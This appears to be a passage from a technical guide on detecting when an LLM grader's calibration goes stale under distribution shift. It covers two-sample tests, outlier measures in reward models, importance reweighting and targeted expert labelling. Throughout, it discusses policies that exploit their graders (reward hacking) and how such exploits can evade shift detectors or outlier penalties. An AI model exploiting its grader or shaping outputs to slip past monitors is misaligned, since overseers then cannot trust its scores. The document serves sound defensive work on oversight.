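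They measure calibration error much as ECE does, but without sorting the predictions into bins. It can never be smaller than the size of the mean residual, and from this they derive a lower bound:

calibration error ≥ accuracy gap − change in average prediction − size of old mean residual

Suppose 80% of answers in the old domain are correct and the calibrated judge predicts 80% on average. In the new domain, only 30% are correct, but the judge still predicts 75% on average. The bound is 50 − 5 − 0, so the calibration error is at least 45 points.

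Because labels are limited, the team must also subtract a margin for sampling error from the bound. For six candidate calibrations, 95% confidence and n labels in each domain, the margin is about 6 × √(3.16/n). With 1,024 labels per domain, the margin is 33 points, which reduces the bound in the example to 12 points. This is enough to prove that the calibration fails if the team tolerates an error of up to 10 points. With 512 labels per domain, the margin is 47 points and the team can't conclude anything from the bound. Below about 140 labels per domain, the certificate can't reject any calibration at a 10-point tolerance, because an accuracy gap can't exceed 100 points.

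With at least 95% probability, the true error of every candidate is at least as large as its bound. The guarantee sets no upper limit on the error, so a bound below the tolerance doesn't mean that the calibration is good. In simulations where the truth was known, the certificate detected 13% of failures with 1,024 labels, 2% with 512, and none with 256 or fewer. On the real data, with 16 labels per domain, it never rejected a calibration.

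The certificate needs many of these labels because it uses the old domain as a reference. The mean residual in the example is −45 points, and a team can estimate it from the new domain alone. With 16 labels, it would be almost four standard errors from zero. The t-test relies on an approximation that the certificate avoids, but it needs far fewer labels to detect a failure this large.

The size of the accuracy gap also doesn't determine whether a calibration will work. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance, and both predictions are accurate in the old domain. In a new domain, 75% of the first half are correct and 25% of the second. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, so the accuracy gap is zero, yet every prediction is wrong by 50 points. The mean residual is also zero, so the t-test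 would miss this too. A large gap can also be harmless. If the predictions stay accurate but 90% of answers now belong to the 75% group, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 70% with no calibration error.

In the experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in the judge's error after recalibration was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from a second model, the correlation was 0.09.

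Afrin and Shihab conclude that a team with 16 labels from the new domain should use them to fit a new calibration. They compare a one-parameter correction, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by a constant, with the two-parameter formula that Agnihotri and Kapoor used. The average Brier scores below follow from the changes they report:

| Correction | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
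|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| One parameter | Old domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| One parameter | New domain | 0.243 | 9% |
| Two parameters | Old domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Two parameters | New domain | 0.278 | 12% |

The 9% and 34% compared in the paper's abstract come from corrections that differ in method as well as in labels. For the one-parameter correction, new labels reduced the share of harmful transfers only from 13% to 9%. A judge that always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, so even the best correction in the table mostly made very overconfident judges less certain.

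The case for new labels is clearer with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, which had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.232. Carrying over the two-parameter correction from another domain worsened the score to 0.284. Fitting the correction on 16 new labels improved the score to 0.180 and made none of the 56 transfers worse, though these results come from a single judge.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new domain if it has no labels from that domain. Suppose two new domains have identical answers and judge scores, but experts would accept 25% of the answers in one and 75% in the other. A method that uses only the answers and scores must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

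## Statistics that compare the old set's items with current outputs

Without labels for the current outputs, a team can't know whether its grader is still accurate on them, but it can measure how much they differ from the items in the old set. The team can repeat this at every checkpoint because it takes no expert time. The team first converts each text into numbers, which can be simple features, such as length and the number of headings, or an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes so that similar texts have nearby vectors. A two-sample test then gives the probability that two groups drawn from one distribution would differ at least as much as the old items and the current outputs do.

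If the old items and the current outputs come from different prompts, changes in what users ask will also affect the test result. A team that wants to isolate changes in the policy can run the current policy on the old prompts.

### Two tests for a difference

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* by Gretton and colleagues (2012), compares average similarities. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, define the similarity between two vectors a and b as

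similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the vectors and σ is the median distance between points in the combined sample. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity near 0. The statistic is

MMD² = average similarity between two old items + average similarity between two current outputs − 2 × average similarity between an old item and a current output

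If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and MMD² is about zero. If the averages are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.47, MMD² is 0.10. To test whether chance could explain that, the team pools all the items, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². If 12 of 1,000 splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 1.2%.

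Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier instead. The team takes equal numbers of old items and current outputs, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them and sets some aside. It trains the classifier to predict the label from the remaining items, then measures its accuracy on the held-out ones. If the two groups come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess. With n held-out items, its accuracy then has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n), so

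standard errors above chance = (accuracy − 0.5) / √(1/(4n))

Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of 200 held-out items. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the result is 2.8 standard errors above chance. Random guessing would score at least this high only about 0.3% of the time.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power gives a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% an 89% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level on 200 held-out items, but only a 41% chance on 50. Half the held-out items must come from the old set, so a team that trains on half its data needs 200 old items to hold out 100. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) therefore considers these tests unsuitable for small data sets, and adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic because it counts only right and wrong answers. Adding more current outputs doesn't solve the problem, because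 a classifier that always answers "current" is right 91% of the time on 200 old items and 2,000 current outputs.

Both tests can work on text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used them to distinguish machine-learning conference papers on different topics, with 138 to 394 held-out papers. A small neural classifier detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of topics, and the standard version of MMD did so in 88% to 100% of trials. But a new kind of mistake would be harder to detect from a text's vocabulary than a difference in topic.

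### What the classifier has found

An accuracy of 60% could come from length alone. Suppose old answers average 300 words and current ones 350, and lengths in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words. A rule that labels answers over 325 words as current and the rest as old is then right 60% of the time.

To find out what the classifier uses, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the items it labels most confidently and the features that influence it most. A team can also pair each current output with an old item of about the same length and train the classifier again on the pairs. If accuracy falls to 50%, length explains the result. The difference in length can still matter, because judges often favour long answers.

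A low p-value is also a poor guide to the size of a difference. An accuracy of 51% on 20,000 held-out items is as many standard errors above chance as 60% on 200. Teams should therefore record the accuracy itself, starting on launch day. If the set was unrepresentative to begin with, a classifier may separate it from real outputs immediately, and only a later rise in accuracy would suggest that the policy has changed.

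### Shift detectors compared on images

Rabanser and colleagues made the most systematic comparison here in 2018, for image classifiers. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating and shifting the images, removing images of one class, and making tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. Most of the alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They then tested whether various detectors flagged the changes, using samples of 10 to 10,000 altered images and a 5% significance level.

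The best detector used the classifier they already had. For each image, the classifier gives a probability for each of ten classes. The researchers compared the old and new distributions of each probability separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because this makes ten tests, they raised an alarm only if one of them had a p-value below 0.5%. The table gives the share of shifts that three of the detectors found:

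| Detector | 20 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, tested separately | 28% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 27% | 45% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 3% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier trained to tell old from new did badly on small samples, which is consistent with the objection about wasted data. Changes in the mix of classes were also hard to detect. When the researchers removed images of one class, even the best method detected the change only 7% of the time with 200 images and 40% with 1,000. A policy's shift toward producing more of one familiar kind of output may be similarly hard to detect.

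For a language-model grader, the closest equivalent of the best detector compares the grader's scores on the old items with its scores on current outputs, both of which teams already have. But a policy trained on the grader's scores is meant to earn higher ones, so this test would raise an alarm whether the policy was improving or exploiting the grader.

Rabanser and colleagues also tried to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They ranked the new images by how confidently the old-versus-new classifier identified them as new, obtained the correct labels for those at the top, and checked how often the original image classifier was right about them. In one experiment, the old photographs showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The detectors found the shift, but the image classifier was as accurate as before. The detectors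 also found a harmless difference between MNIST's standard training and test images, partly because the sixes lean slightly further right in the training set. Rotating, moving and zooming the digits reduced accuracy, and checking the top-ranked images against their correct labels revealed the drop.

The researchers report that this check needed only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images in the sample. If a shift affects only some items, however, accuracy on the top-ranked items will usually be lower than overall accuracy.

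### Outliers inside a reward model

Later work on language models looks for unusual outputs in a reward model's internal representation. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that compresses each response X into a vector S and predicts the human preference Y from that vector alone. They trained it to maximize

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and β is a constant. The first term favours vectors that predict preferences, and the second penalizes any other detail about the response. The researchers hoped that such a model would ignore irrelevant features such as length.

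They noticed that many bad responses from trained policies lay far from the starting policy's responses in this space. To measure this, they proposed the cluster separation index (CSI). The calculation groups the current policy's responses into clusters, finds each cluster's centre, and measures the distance from that centre to the nearest response by the starting policy:

CSI = sum over clusters of (number of responses in the cluster) × (distance to the nearest starting response)

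For example, if 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the CSI is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8, or 125.

When Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower when they used InfoRM. This experiment had no gold score to compare with the jump. Instead, GPT-4 labelled responses as overoptimized if they were too cautious, departed from what the user wanted, or contained much repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the responses it labelled this way were outliers. Miao and colleagues also ran experiments with a gold reward model, in which training against an ordinary reward model lowered the gold score, but those tested InfoRM as a source of reward.

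The CSI can miss the growth of an exploit that was already present in the old outputs. In the earlier shortcut example, 2% of old outputs used the shortcut and 30% of current ones do. If the starting responses include even one typical shortcut output, the new cluster's centre will be close to it, and the CSI will hardly change.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the CSI with a measure of how far each response lies from the average. The Mahalanobis distance of a response with vector s is

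D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

where μ is the average of the starting policy's vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. With a single coordinate, D is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also detects unusual combinations. Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9. A response two standard deviations above average on both has a D of 2.1. A response two standard deviations above on one and two below on the other has a D of 8.9, because high values of one coordinate normally go with high values of the other.

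If the starting vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. In the two-coordinate example, the p-values are about 12% for the first response and practically zero for the second. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of current responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 1%. With a 1% threshold, an unchanged policy should score about 1%. Real vectors may not be normally distributed, so a team should check this baseline on starting responses that it did not use to calculate μ and Σ.

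The researchers tested the distance on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets for the main analysis and 15 in all. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than the trained policies' other responses. This is broader evidence than the single jump in the CSI, but it still depends on GPT-4's labels, which may miss plausible answers with subtle errors. Such answers would lower a gold score without looking strange.

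The pattern also depends on the special reward model. Miao and colleagues did not find it in ordinary reward models in either 2024 or 2025. A team that uses a hosted LLM judge would have to train such a model on preference data just to monitor its policy.

The 2025 work also subtracts a multiple of D from the reward to teach the policy to avoid outliers. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 judged the policy trained with this penalty better than the one trained without it on 39% of prompts about harmful requests and worse on 16%, with the rest tied. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 28% and 24%. But once a team trains on D, a low outlier probability is weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the grader, because the policy may have learned to do so with outputs that look typical.

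### Reweighting the old items

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a result of distribution shift. A reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so training fits it most closely to the kinds of output that are common in its data, which come from the starting policy. After the policy changes, a different reward model would fit its outputs better, and ordinary training won't produce that model even with unlimited data from the starting policy. In a small simulation with two-dimensional actions instead of text, the reward model became less accurate on the current policy's actions as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

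Their remedy is to give more weight to old items that the current policy would be likely to produce. The importance weight of an output y is

w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y)

where π(y) is its probability under the current policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting one. For a pair of responses, the weight is the product of the two. The researchers retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with these weights, without any new labels.

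A team could use the same weights to estimate a grader's current agreement from its old calibration set. In the shortcut example, each shortcut item would get a weight of 0.30/0.02, or 15, and each ordinary item a weight of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. The weighted agreement would average 71%, the true figure. But in a set of 200 items, the four shortcut items would carry 30% of the total weight. The effective sample size, usually calculated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), would be only about 40 equally weighted items.

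The method fails if the old set contains no similar items. Suppose the shortcut made up only 0.5% of old outputs. A random set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. A set with none has only ordinary items, so its weighted agreement is 93% however common the shortcut has since become. The one warning sign is that the weights average only 0.70 over the old items, instead of about 1, because 30% of current outputs have no counterpart in the set.

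A language model gives every possible output a probability above zero, so the old policy could in theory have produced anything the new one does. This satisfies the formal condition for importance weighting, but a finite set can still lack the outputs that the new policy produces. Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much worse their reward model can be than the best available one. The bound is proportional to the largest weight, which can be very large for text. If the current policy makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more likely, the response has a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000.

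In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01. With weights this close to 1, it isn't clear how much the reweighting itself contributed. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had a gold reward model compare its summaries with reference summaries:

| Training | Summaries preferred to the reference |
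|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| The same, after retraining the reward model once with weights | 68.6% |
| The same, after retraining it twice | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the 12-point gain came from changing the KL penalty, which needs no weights. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs of the same method in the main comparison typically differed by two or three points, so the extra point from the first retraining could be chance.

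A team that doesn't have the policies' probabilities can instead estimate weights with the old-versus-new classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old items and current outputs, and gives an output a probability f of being current, the estimated weight is f/(1 − f). An f of 0.94 corresponds to a weight of about 16. As f approaches 1, the weight grows without limit, and the old set provides less and less information about that kind of output.

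### Shift without harm, and harm without shift

A significant difference between the old items and current outputs doesn't show that the calibration set is stale. The photographs taken from new angles were easy to distinguish from the old ones but just as easy to classify. Landesberg and Narayan's coverage diagnostics also fell below their minimum for two policies on which the old calibration still passed. Like the self-internalization gap, these statistics measure only the policy's outputs, not whether the grader judges them correctly.

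Still, a shift is a good reason to investigate. The poor generalization that Liu and colleagues describe particularly affects reward models that output only a score, so two teams with different graders might need to respond differently to the same change in outputs.

Missing a shift is the more dangerous mistake, because a team that sees no shift may stop looking. Suppose 5% of current outputs use a new exploit that never appears in the old set, and nothing else has changed. Even a perfect classifier can identify only those outputs as current. If it labels everything else old, it gets every old item right but only 5% of current outputs, so its accuracy is 52.5% when half the test items are old and half are current. With 200 such held-out items, the test has about a 17% chance of detecting the shift. It would need about 2,500 for an 80% chance. A real classifier would do worse, because if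 it trained on 100 current outputs, it would have only about five examples of the exploit to learn from.

Rabanser and colleagues saw the same problem with images. Given 200 images, their best detector found 70% of shifts that affected every image and 28% of those that affected one in ten. They suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases. If the Mahalanobis test flags 1% of ordinary outputs and all of those that use the exploit, it will flag about 60 of 1,000 current outputs instead of the expected 10, far more than chance would explain. This works only if the exploit is unusual in the chosen representation. A small calibration set also limits the number of coordinates, because Σ can't be inverted if there are more coordinates than old items. With 200 items, a team would have to reduce an embedding of 1,000 numbers to perhaps 10 or 20, and could lose the information that distinguishes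 the exploit.

A harmful change may not appear in the representation. For example, a proof with a false step can have almost the same embedding as a correct one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that data can change while its compressed representation stays the same. They consider this very unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the detector, and they don't offer their method as a defence against such attempts. Training against a grader resembles deliberate evasion more than ordinary drift does, because it selects outputs that the grader wrongly accepts. It doesn't select outputs that avoid the shift test unless the test is part of the reward, but it doesn't make the exploit easy to detect either.

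### Choosing what experts label next

A team can avoid both mistakes by using the statistic to choose which outputs experts review, and letting the experts judge the grader. This extends Rabanser and colleagues' check for harmful shifts. The team trains the old-versus-new classifier, applies it to current outputs that it was not trained on, and sends experts a larger share of the outputs with a high f. The other outputs must still have some chance of being selected, as in any weighted spot check, which also lets the team find errors that the classifier doesn't associate with a shift.

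Suppose a grader was wrong on 8% of outputs when the team first checked it. The team now has 1,000 current outputs and enough expert time for 100 labels. It assigns 50 labels to the 100 outputs that look newest and 50 to the other 900, choosing at random within each group. These invented results lead to different conclusions:

| Grader's errors among the 50 newest-looking | Grader's errors among the other 50 | Estimated overall error | Likely explanation |
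|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8% | The outputs have shifted, but the grader copes |
| 20 | 4 | 11.2% | The set is stale for the new kind of output |
| 4 | 12 | 22% | The grader is failing on outputs that look familiar |

The estimated error weights the two groups' error rates by their true shares, which in the second row gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 8% = 11.2%. This estimate is only accurate to about seven points either way, so the team couldn't distinguish it from the original 8%. The 20 errors among the newest-looking outputs are far more informative, because 50 labels would reveal only about four errors if the grader were still wrong on 8% of that group.

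In the second row, the team can add the 50 newest-looking outputs to the calibration set so that later reweighting has similar items to upweight. In the third row, a better shift detector might help, but the team first needs to read the 12 errors. The errors may share a feature that the representation left out, or the experts' standard may have changed.

This way of choosing outputs may not always find more errors than random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues tested it on images they had altered themselves. In a simulation by Gao, Hu and colleagues, choosing outputs by the judges' disagreement did worse than choosing at random. A team can check the method on its own data by comparing the error rate in the newest-looking outputs with the rate in the rest over several rounds. If the newest-looking outputs don't have a higher rate, the team can go back to random sampling.
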